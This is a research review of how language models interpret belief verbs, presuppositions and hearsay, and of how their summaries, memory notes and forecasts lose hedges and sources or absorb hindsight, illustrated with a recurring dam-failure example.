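The word "thinks" can make a model more likely to conclude that somebody is wrong. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using a classic test from child psychology. John puts a book in a box, and somebody else moves it to a basket. In some versions John watches, so he should believe the book is in the basket. In others he is away, so he should still believe it's in the box. The story ends with either "John thinks the book is in the…" or "John looks for the book in the…", and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word.

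They ran 192 versions of such stories through 41 open-weight models. Only 14 models reliably took account of whether the character had seen the move. The best model got 74.5 per cent of the stories right, the average model 56.4 per cent, and people about 83 per cent.

"Thinks" made both models and people more likely to choose the old location, the answer that matches the false belief. For the 613 human participants, it multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.8. The effect on the median model was almost the same, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. Trott and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary text that "thinks" can hint that a belief is false.

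*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same stories. The word "thinks" made models more accurate when the character's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. Larger models did better on the false beliefs but worse on the true ones. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect, but further training in step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity linked to "think" and could change the models' answers by adjusting it.

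When a character's belief is true, the models' errors are failures to attribute that belief. John watches the book go into the basket, but the model still treats him as thinking it's in the box. A model that reads "the manager thought that the slab was cracked" might similarly lean towards treating the manager as mistaken, although nobody has tested that sentence. People show the effect too, and it grows with size in open-weight models, so it may well exist in larger commercial ones. But these stories contain very little information, and a real record would usually give a model better evidence than the verb.

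### Questions that take something for granted

Someone who asks "Does the board know that the slab is cracked?" normally takes the crack for granted. Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, tested whether models' ratings reflect this. They reused Degen and Tonhauser's 20 verbs and the question about whether Julian dances salsa, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 1 how certain the speaker was that he does.

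For "know", GPT-4's ratings were almost identical to people's on average, while GPT-4o's were 0.12 lower and GPT-3.5's were 0.28 lower. For "think", all three models' ratings of the speaker's certainty were 0.16 to 0.25 lower than people's. The models' ratings, like people's, didn't divide the verbs into factive and non-factive groups.

Background facts, such as whether Julian was Cuban or German, also affected the models' ratings. The fact that made the claim more likely raised ratings by an average of 0.08 for GPT-4, 0.18 for GPT-3.5 and 0.20 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.14 for people. When the fact made the claim unlikely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave similar ratings for nearly every verb except "know" and "be annoyed", so their ratings in those cases depended mostly on plausibility and little on the verb.

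Pan and Bergen compared the models with a mathematical account of conversation called the Rational Speech Act framework. In its standard form, a listener works out what a speaker believes by asking how likely a speaker with each possible belief would be to choose those words:

P(belief | words) ∝ P(belief) × P(words | belief).

An example with invented figures shows how a listener should combine the verb with background knowledge. Suppose a speaker who is certain that the slab is cracked would ask "Does the board know that it's cracked?" with probability 0.6, and a speaker who isn't certain would ask it with probability 0.1. If the listener initially put the probability that the speaker was certain at 0.5, the question raises it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 0.86. If the listener started at 0.1, the question raises it only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 0.4.

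A variant of this model predicted people's ratings for "know" and "think" better than any of the three language models did. Pan and Bergen conclude that matching people's judgments might require explicit representations of belief. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because they had set the mathematical model's parameters using human ratings of the same verbs but had not fitted the language models to those ratings. The language models are also now old.

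A model may recognize what a question assumes and still not object when the assumption is false. A user who asks "Why did the board do nothing when it knew the spillway would fail?" assumes that the board knew. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how models respond to false assumptions, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They put each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true.

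Models that reasoned before they answered were 2 to 11 points more accurate overall than the same models without reasoning, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best and GPT-OSS 20B the worst. With the most insistent requests, the failure rate was 37 to 70 per cent. Those requests ask for a one-sided article, so some failures may come more from following the instruction than from missing the assumption. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

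Reasoning also made models more likely to take a side on claims that were partly true and partly false, when the right response was to say so. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that response 18.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and only 5.0 per cent of the time with it. Claims about what an organisation knew are often partly true. "The company knew about the danger" may be true of an engineer but not of the board, so a model that simply agrees or disagrees will mislead the user.

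Telling a model to challenge every assumption is only a partial solution, because the model may wrongly correct a user who says, for example, that the engineer knew about the cracks. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking assumptions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

### Hearsay

A model also has to distinguish learning something from hearing that somebody said it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this on 15 combinations of models and settings, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a conclusion, then estimated it again with one more piece of information. For example, if people are carrying umbrellas over wet ground, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes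 that less likely.

Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the models' estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. With the second, 13 of the 15 models moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The other two, GPT-OSS 120B and the small Qwen 3.5 4B, showed no clear difference. So the distinction isn't limited to the largest models.

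The models discounted hearsay modestly, giving it about four-fifths of the effect of stated information on gpt-6.1-sol and about six-sevenths on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang had no human estimates for comparison, so we can't tell whether the discount is too small. A small discount seems reasonable when a passer-by mentions a festival, because there probably is one. It would be more worrying for a company's account of its own conduct, but Jhang did not vary who was speaking.

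The reduction was also uneven. For gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay against the conclusion lost a third of its force, while hearsay supporting it lost a tenth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar difference. Jhang noticed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. In seven of the combinations, including those with gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hearsay also moved estimates in the wrong direction more often than stated information did. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened in 7.9 per cent of cases with stated information and 12.5 per cent with hearsay.

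None of the wordings used "knows". The study therefore shows that models treat a report differently from a fact, but it does not show whether they distinguish "the engineer said that the slab was cracked" from "the engineer knew that the slab was cracked".

### Rules and reasoning in newer models

Newer models can often recognise what a verb commits a speaker to, but they may be recalling a rule. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *Assertion and Belief*, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several Gemma 4 models, on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but a speaker can't sensibly assert them together, because people present themselves as believing what they assert. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

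Almost all the models ranked such sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. Their responses also reflected that the problem lies in asserting the sentence. When the speaker was a pupil who read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 points without reasoning and 53 points with it.

Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what it would say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker must be in to have said a given sentence. The answers didn't match. The models answered that if they had evidence of rain but didn't believe it was raining, they would say only that it wasn't raining. But they also answered that someone who said "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be in that situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in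 more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, so they seem to have recognised a famous puzzle and applied what they had read about it.

A model that has read enough linguistics will correctly say that "know" is factive, and recalling that rule is useful. But to apply it to a company's files, the model also has to work out from meetings, memos and distribution lists who had which information. The leading models of 2026 have improved most at this task, though they still do worse than people.

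A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports results on a test that gives credit only if a model answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

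The models still did noticeably worse than people at working out who had access to a piece of information and who could answer a question about it. In the dam case, the equivalent task is working out that the manager had read the memo and the board had not. A model that gets this wrong will blame the wrong people even if it understands what "knew" means.

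## What happens to sources and doubt when models summarise events?

A model can interpret every verb in a record correctly and still leave out who made a claim, or how sure that person was, when it rewrites the record. "Police said that the driver had been drinking" can become "the driver had been drinking", and "the engineer thought that the spillway might fail" can become "the spillway was going to fail".

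Several researchers have measured such losses in summaries, stories, answers and notes that models wrote. None of the researchers counted how often models write "knew", "realized" or "feared", or checked whether those verbs matched what people thought at the time, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models attribute knowledge.

### "Police said"

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite 2,000 English-language news articles. All three models were small and cheap compared with the leading ones. Each article became a summary, with a target of 55 per cent of the original length, and a story of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a historian. The two models that hadn't written a text then judged it.

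The judges looked for six kinds of distortion. When they found one in a story, they also decided whether the narrator's point of view justified it. For example, a story told by a victim can reasonably leave out things the victim couldn't have known. The table shows how often, on average, a judge found an unjustified distortion of each kind.

| Distortion | Example or description | Summaries (%) | Stories (%) |
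|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | "Police said" becomes plain fact | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| Selective omission | The text drops more substance than its length requires | 43.7 | 32.9 |
| Invented addition | The text contains facts or opinions that the article doesn't | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| Vanishing actor | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Causal fading | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4 | 16.9 |
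| Role reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Claim laundering was common in both forms, but the 44.9 per cent figure is rough because the judges differed widely in strictness. The standard deviation between them was 24.5 percentage points.

The table also doesn't prove that summaries launder claims more often than stories do. A summary has no narrator whose viewpoint could justify a change, so every detection in a summary counted as unjustified. A simple program that looked for phrases like "police said" found 0.65 per 100 words in the summaries and 0.28 in the stories. That count is also imperfect, because a story that omits a claim loses the phrase without laundering the claim.

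Some of the lost attributions were probably harmless. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, points out that dropping "according to the AP" is a normal part of summarising news. If the Associated Press reports that a bridge reopened on Monday, few readers need to know which agency said so. But a summary that shortens "according to the company, nobody had read the inspection report" to "nobody had read the inspection report" states the company's side of a dispute as fact. Park and colleagues told their judges to flag any attributed claim that a text restated as fact, so the 44.9 per cent includes both kinds of omission.

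Summaries also lose dates, which matter for any claim about what someone knew at a particular time. The summaries kept 51 per cent of the dates in the articles, roughly in proportion to the summaries' length, while the stories kept only 22 per cent. These figures are probably a little low, because the program looked for matching text and would have missed reworded dates. Still, a summary that drops dates in proportion to everything else can easily lose the one that shows whether the manager read the memo before or after the last chance to repair the slab.

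### Opinions that become facts

Models make the same mistake when they answer questions about a set of documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave some or all of them to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. They then asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific one about testimony in particular court cases.

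Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 per cent) contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM. The models seldom invented names or figures. More often they presented somebody's view as fact, as when a senator's opinion at a hearing became an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Hedges such as "is seen as" didn't solve the problem, because the model still hadn't identified whose view it was.

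The models also made confident claims about what speakers intended, with no basis in the documents. This is the closest that Hagar and colleagues came to observing a false "knew". Intention and knowledge are both states of mind, so a model that attributes intentions to people without evidence might attribute knowledge to them too.

One of the three researchers did all the labelling, which covered a single topic. Even if the 40 answers had been a random sample, 12 out of 40 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistake models make than of how often they make them.

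The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised a much larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. The most common kind was sourcing, with significant problems in 31 per cent of answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and no other assistant had them in more than 24 per cent.

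The journalists also rated whether each answer made clear what was fact and what was somebody's opinion. The EBU says the assistants struggled with this, as well as with fast-moving stories and complicated timelines. 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. "Did the board know?" is more like the Orbán question, because the answer depends on whose account the writer accepts.

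In another answer, Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children and gave no source. An evaluator at the Canadian broadcaster CBC objected that information about Putin's family is never public, apart from rumour and speculation. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have said "we don't know". "We don't know" is often the right answer about the past as well, since many records don't show what a person believed.

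These answers are now well over a year old, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure in July 2026. By then, 10 per cent of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

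### Who did it

The last three distortions in the table change who did what to whom, or what caused what. Park and colleagues call these accountability distortions. They were rare in summaries, but judges found vanishing actors about six times as often in stories and causal fading about seven times as often. The judges' strictness can't explain the increase, because each judge found many more of these distortions in stories than in summaries.

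Many of these distortions concerned a perpetrator, and most of those clearly made the perpetrator look better or worse. Of these, 67.4 per cent made the perpetrator seem less responsible. The figure is still about 66 per cent without the stories narrated by perpetrators. This pattern was strongest in stories told by a "neutral observer", where 35 distortions reduced the perpetrator's responsibility and 2 increased it. Stories told by bereaved relatives were the only ones in which more distortions increased responsibility than reduced it.

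One article reported that a man in Cagliari, Italy, had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then "allegedly raped her". In the neutral observer's version, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The model kept the word "alleged", but its sentence no longer identifies the man as the alleged attacker. An editor who checked only for missing hedges would miss this change.

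The equivalent in the dam case would be turning "the manager ignored the memo" into "the memo had no effect". Neither sentence contains a verb of knowing, but the second leaves out the manager, whose knowledge is in question. If models tend to soften responsibility in this way, under-attribution may be as much of a risk as a false "knew".

A check for contradictions doesn't catch these changes. Park and colleagues checked 1,445 stories about events such as crimes, disasters and attacks, and found that 562 contained nothing that contradicted the original article. At least one judge still found an accountability distortion in 34.0 per cent of those. The two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 stories, or about 5 per cent, so the higher figure depends on trusting a single small model.

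Pairs of judges disagreed on 65.9 per cent of accountability judgments that implicated a perpetrator, compared with 2.7 per cent of other accountability judgments. The way the cases were grouped probably explains part of this gap. Judges named a perpetrator only after finding an unjustified distortion, so the first group excludes every text in which neither judge found one, while the second seems to include those texts. Still, when one judge thought a text had distorted a perpetrator's role, the other usually disagreed.

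The three researchers then separately relabelled 50 of the disputed cases. In 32 of these, the judges had disagreed about whether there was a distortion, and the researchers were unanimous on 13 of them. In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the distortion, and the researchers were unanimous on only 2 of them. One researcher thought 15 of the 18 were justified, while another thought 12 were not.

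People who check verbs will probably have the same difficulty. Two editors may agree that a model changed "feared" to "expected" but disagree about whether that was a fair way to shorten the sentence. The study's judges would probably also have missed some false uses of "knew", because their instructions allowed them to accept a narrator's inner states as part of the storytelling. They might have accepted a perpetrator saying "I knew what would happen", whatever the article had reported.

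### Notes that a model writes for later

Many AI assistants keep a memory, a store of short notes that a model writes during one conversation and reads in later ones. Kwon studied how models change people's statements when writing these notes. In one of his examples, a user says that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Kwon calls it "factwashing" when a note keeps the claim but drops the information a reader would need to check it, such as who said it or how sure they were.

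He then looked at notes that a human labeller had marked as likely to mislead a later reader. Of 20 such notes from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55 per cent) were misleading because the model had dropped a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim. Of 29 such notes from business emails, 2 (7 per cent) were misleading for that reason.

These are shares of the misleading notes, not of all the hearsay that models store. Kwon also regards 55 per cent as an upper bound, because he constructed the conversations to contain hearsay. Kwon was the only labeller for the emails. When he relabelled 40 of the notes without seeing his first answers, he gave 28 the same label.

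The emails came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and people have searched its files for evidence of what its executives knew. Few of the misleading notes from those files were misleading because of lost hedges. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or merely inferred. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could produce a report, and the model noted that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Invented facts may therefore be a bigger risk than lost hedges for someone who uses a model to search a company's records.

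Models that check such notes can miss the problem. Kwon asked two models whether each of 44 notes would mislead a later reader. The human labeller had marked 20 as misleading, but Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 6 of these and Claude Sonnet 5 caught half. The models explained that a note had captured the "core fact". They had checked whether the note kept the claim, but gave too little weight to whether it kept the same degree of uncertainty. But on a separate set of notes with deliberately unusual wording, Haiku caught 92 per cent of the misleading ones.

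A lost hedge matters more if another model then relies on the note. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, had five models decide whether to give an employee access to files, using an incorrect stored note about her clearance. When the note stated her clearance as a plain fact, all five models wrongly granted 81 per cent of her requests. When the same claim began with "rumor has it", four models granted none and the fifth granted 40 per cent.

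Naming a source made much less difference. Four of the five models granted as many requests, or nearly as many, when "a user states" was added before the claim. Most of them also treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. This fits Jhang's finding that newer models only modestly discount claims introduced by "someone said that". If a summary contains the sentence "According to the engineer, the board knew about the cracks", a later model may still treat the board's knowledge as established, despite the attribution.

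### How "feared" could become "knew"

These findings suggest how a careful statement could turn into a false "knew" over several rewrites. No study described here has tested the whole process, so it is a hypothesis. Suppose that three summaries of the dam affair follow one another, and each model sees only the previous summary and the news that the spillway failed:

1. The engineers feared that the spillway might fail in a large flood.
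2. The engineers expected the spillway to fail in a flood.
3. The engineers knew that the spillway would fail.

The second model shortens the sentence by dropping "might" and "large". Without "might", "feared" looks like an emotional way of saying "expected", so a model writing in a neutral tone may replace it with "expected". But "expected" implies that failure was likely, while "feared" can describe a risk of 1 in 10.

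The third model then has a summary in which a group of engineers expected the failure, and information that the failure happened. Together these describe a true belief held by experts who presumably had good grounds for it. Truth, belief and good grounds are the three traditional conditions for knowledge, so "knew" looks like a sensible reading of the second summary, and only someone who returns to the memo will see that it is false.

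Small losses can add up over several rewrites. If each rewrite independently has an 85 per cent chance of keeping a hedge, to use an invented figure, the hedge has about a 52 per cent chance (0.85⁴) of surviving four rewrites. A model given only the previous summary has no way to restore a hedge that was lost earlier, and an editor who compares each summary with the one before it will find only a small change each time.

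The broadcasters' test includes a real case of two such steps, although it involves a quotation rather than a verb of knowing. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT then quoted Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war". The evaluator thought the outlets' paraphrase had probably caused the mistake.

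Some steps in the dam example have more evidence than others. Several studies show that models drop hedges and sources. Only Kwon's access experiment shows that later models rely on the more confident wording, and it tested decisions about files, not the choice of a verb. None of these studies tests the last step, in which a model combines "expected" with the outcome and writes "knew". Other experiments test whether knowing the outcome changes what models say about earlier beliefs.

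The hypothesis has another weakness. The studies mostly measured deletions, but the dam example requires a model to replace one verb with another. If a model only deletes "the engineers feared that", this leaves "the spillway might fail in a large flood", which doesn't attribute any belief to anyone.

Deleting sources and doubts could still lead to "knew" when a model combines summaries. One summary might state as fact that the spillway was going to fail, because a model had dropped the engineer's name and her doubts. Another might correctly report that the manager had read about the spillway in a memo. A model that combined the two could conclude that the manager knew the spillway was going to fail. Each summary would support part of that claim, although nobody at the company had ever believed all of it.

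The same process can clear people who deserve blame. "The company said that the slab had passed its last inspection" may become "the slab had passed its last inspection", and a later model may infer that the managers had no reason to worry. "The engineer knew that the slab was cracked" may become "the engineer had concerns about the slab", and then "some staff had concerns". Park and colleagues found that distortions about perpetrators more often reduced their responsibility than increased it, at least in stories, so errors in this direction may be just as common.

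Both directions depend on a later model no longer having the original words. When Kwon gave tentative remarks to two memory tools that rewrite what users say, both turned the remarks into confident facts every time. A third tool, which stored each remark word for word, never did. When a model has to shorten its notes, the layout may also help. Kwon (2026) found in *Explicit, Not Longer* that doubts survived more often in their own labelled field than in brackets after the claim.

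## Do models let the outcome colour what they say was known before?

A model that summarises the dam affair can learn how it ended from its training text or from the document it is summarising. Most writing about a disaster dates from after it, so a model trained on that writing has usually learned the outcome along with the earlier events. News articles and inquiry reports also tend to state the outcome near the top. A model given only the engineer's memo may still have been trained on news stories about the failure, and a model whose training text ends before the failure can still get the outcome from the user's document.

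Search tools can also reveal the outcome to a model. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster* how hard it is to restrict a model's searches to what was available on an earlier date. They call the resulting error "foreknowledge bias".

### What a model remembers about a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory of outcomes with a question that contains almost no information. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity, is the probability that the model gives to the two definite answers:

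lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down).

In July 2020, for example, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and the date of the rise, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. A model could also give a definite answer by guessing, but this seems to have been rare, because the averages were well above zero for the years covered by the training data, which ended in December 2023, and close to zero for the following year.

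Gao and colleagues tested whether a model sets aside its memory of an outcome when asked for a forecast. They had it judge from news headlines whether a share price would rise. Its judgments predicted the next day's price better where its lookahead propensity was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity strengthened the prediction by about 32 per cent, and by about 12 per cent for forecasts of companies' investment spending. Neither effect was detectable in the period after the training data ended, which is good evidence that the model's memory was influencing its forecasts.

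*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) investigated what triggers such memories by testing 15 models from seven companies on 258 monthly snapshots of the American economy, each containing only figures published by that month. For each snapshot, the models had to propose eight market hypotheses, each with a direction. Every snapshot came in four versions: with its date and some background, with only its date, with neither, and with a false date 66 months from the true one.

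Jia then compared 11 crisis months, such as October 2008 and March 2020, with the 36 months of three calm years. He subtracted the share of pessimistic hypotheses in the calm months from the share in the crisis months. If a model worked only from the economic figures, adding the date shouldn't change this gap. But the date widened it in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. It had no clear effect in any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it.

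When real figures from one month carried the date of another, the models' pessimism tended to follow the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than when he sorted them by the true ones.

Not all of this is hindsight. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had already collapsed by October 2008, so people had reasons to be gloomy that the economic figures didn't show. Jia therefore describes the leak as knowledge of the period, which doesn't have to include the outcome. Historians need the same distinction, because a summary of what bankers knew in October 2008 should draw on that month's news but not November's.

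Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B could recall outcomes from before their training text ended but didn't seem to use them, as adding the date made no detectable difference to their hypotheses. Later models may not share this resistance. In a 2026 Qwen model with about as many active parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the date widened the gap by 23.7 points. Jia can't say whether the cause was a change in training methods or more recent training text.

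Hiding the date may not be enough either. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points, and the background information widened it by another 19.4.

### Telling a model to forget

One obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the time. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction, with a cutoff date of 1 January 2023, on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. About 200 questions were settled before any of the models' training text ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were settled after all the models' training text ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

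The team scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The instruction removed 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the questions they had probably seen. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91 per cent, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make the instruction less effective for summaries of disasters and wars.

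The later questions might have been harder, so a cleaner comparison is between two models on the same questions, those settled in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a 63 per cent chance and always giving it a 55 per cent chance. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions too recent for either model, so general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's lead.

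Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem. When asked to reason step by step under the instruction, the three models specially trained to reason produced text free of later information 98.8 per cent of the time. Yet their advantage on questions they had probably seen was 0.097 points of Brier score, compared with 0.067 for the other six. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers a way to check a model's explanation claim by claim for later knowledge and weight each leak by its importance to the decision. This method should catch a summary that mentions a later event, but not one in which knowing about the event has only made the writer more confident.

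To follow the instruction, a model must also be able to tell which facts came later. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 to put familiar events in order. The models got the whole order right much less often as the lists grew longer, although they were usually close. Even a small error could make a model misjudge whether the engineer's memo came before the last chance to repair the slab.

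### When the document gives away the ending

Medical records are useful for testing the effect of the document, because each result is dated and a doctor's decision should rest on the results available when it was made. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 admissions to a Chinese heart department and asked models for a decision at successive points in each stay. In one condition the models saw only the results available at that point, and in the other they saw all the results of the stay from the start. Neither condition included the doctors' own opinions or diagnoses.

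With the complete record, 51.2 per cent of the decisions before the end of the stay openly relied on results that did not yet exist. The rate ranged from 21.6 per cent for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B to 83.9 per cent for MedGemma-27B. A separate model judged whether each decision was defensible given what could be known when the patient needed it. It accepted 69.7 per cent of decisions in the step-by-step condition and 41.9 per cent with the complete record.

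Checking the models' working diagnoses against the final diagnosis would have missed this. The working diagnoses already included the final diagnosis in 90.9 per cent of decisions made with the complete record, slightly more than the 87.4 per cent made without that record. A fact-checker makes the same mistake by approving "the company knew the spillway would fail" because the spillway did fail.

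Strong models had this problem too. GPT-5.6 Sol made at least one clinically unacceptable decision in 7.3 per cent of stays when it saw the evidence step by step, and in 65.6 per cent when it saw the complete record. But Chen and colleagues gave the same instructions in both conditions, so these figures show what models do with a complete record by default. A model told firmly to disregard later results might do better.

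Matsuura and colleagues studied how future data affects models' clinical judgment in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026). According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models, which showed a much larger effect than people do. That experiment is closer to the question of whom readers blame than any forecast is, but its models are now old.

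A document can still contain hindsight after the outcome is deleted. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, had four small models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for emergency patients. The models were right 25.4 per cent of the time with what was on file when the patient arrived, 39.7 per cent with a summary that another model had written from the later records, and 45.3 per cent with the history from the patient's discharge papers. A filter had rejected summaries that gave away the diagnosis. Removing every diagnostic term from all the texts lowered the scores but left the differences between them unchanged.

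Some of the extra detail may not come from hindsight, because patients tell doctors things on arrival that these databases don't record. The differences are therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. But an author who knows the diagnosis also knows which symptoms to mention. Likewise, an inquiry report on the dam would still focus on the cracks even if someone deleted every sentence about the failure.

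Models have the same advantage when they choose the evidence themselves. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 cases by requesting one fact at a time. After 12 requests it was right 52.5 per cent of the time. In another test, it read each whole case, without the diagnosis, and picked the 12 most useful facts. A fresh session that saw only those facts was right 77.3 per cent of the time. In 64.6 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5's first six requests had not obtained the fact it ranked first after reading the whole case. So if a model puts the engineer's memo at the top of a summary, that doesn't show that the memo stood out when it arrived.

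Some medical benchmarks use a model to invent the results of tests the patient never had, and that model often sees the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues expected hindsight in these invented results but found almost none. Giving several such models the diagnosis made their invented laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points better at predicting it. This is weaker evidence that models resist hindsight than it seems, because the models had already read the discharge history, which revealed much of the answer. Still, the invented results pointed to the diagnosis less strongly than real ones did, so having the answer didn't make the models exaggerate it.

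### Lessons written after a failure

Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next. If a sound decision fails by bad luck, the agent may condemn the decision in its lesson. Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools. The better tool had worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full log showing that the other tool was worse, and chose a tool for the next run.

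Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4 per cent after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson had no such effect when luck had gone the other way and the worse tool had succeeded. Sessions then chose that tool 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note.

Part of the effect may have been reasonable caution. The effect was 18.1 points in tasks where the log had no information about whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could be a sign of a fault. It was 4.2 points where failures were described in the log as independent. Models writing lessons after a failure were also asked for recovery procedures, which encourages them to look for something to change.

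Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". These three models give the clearest case of setting an outcome aside, and they are among the newest in any of these experiments.

Better instructions helped some of the others. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, the average fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. A single neutral instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 per cent. Neither instruction made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4.

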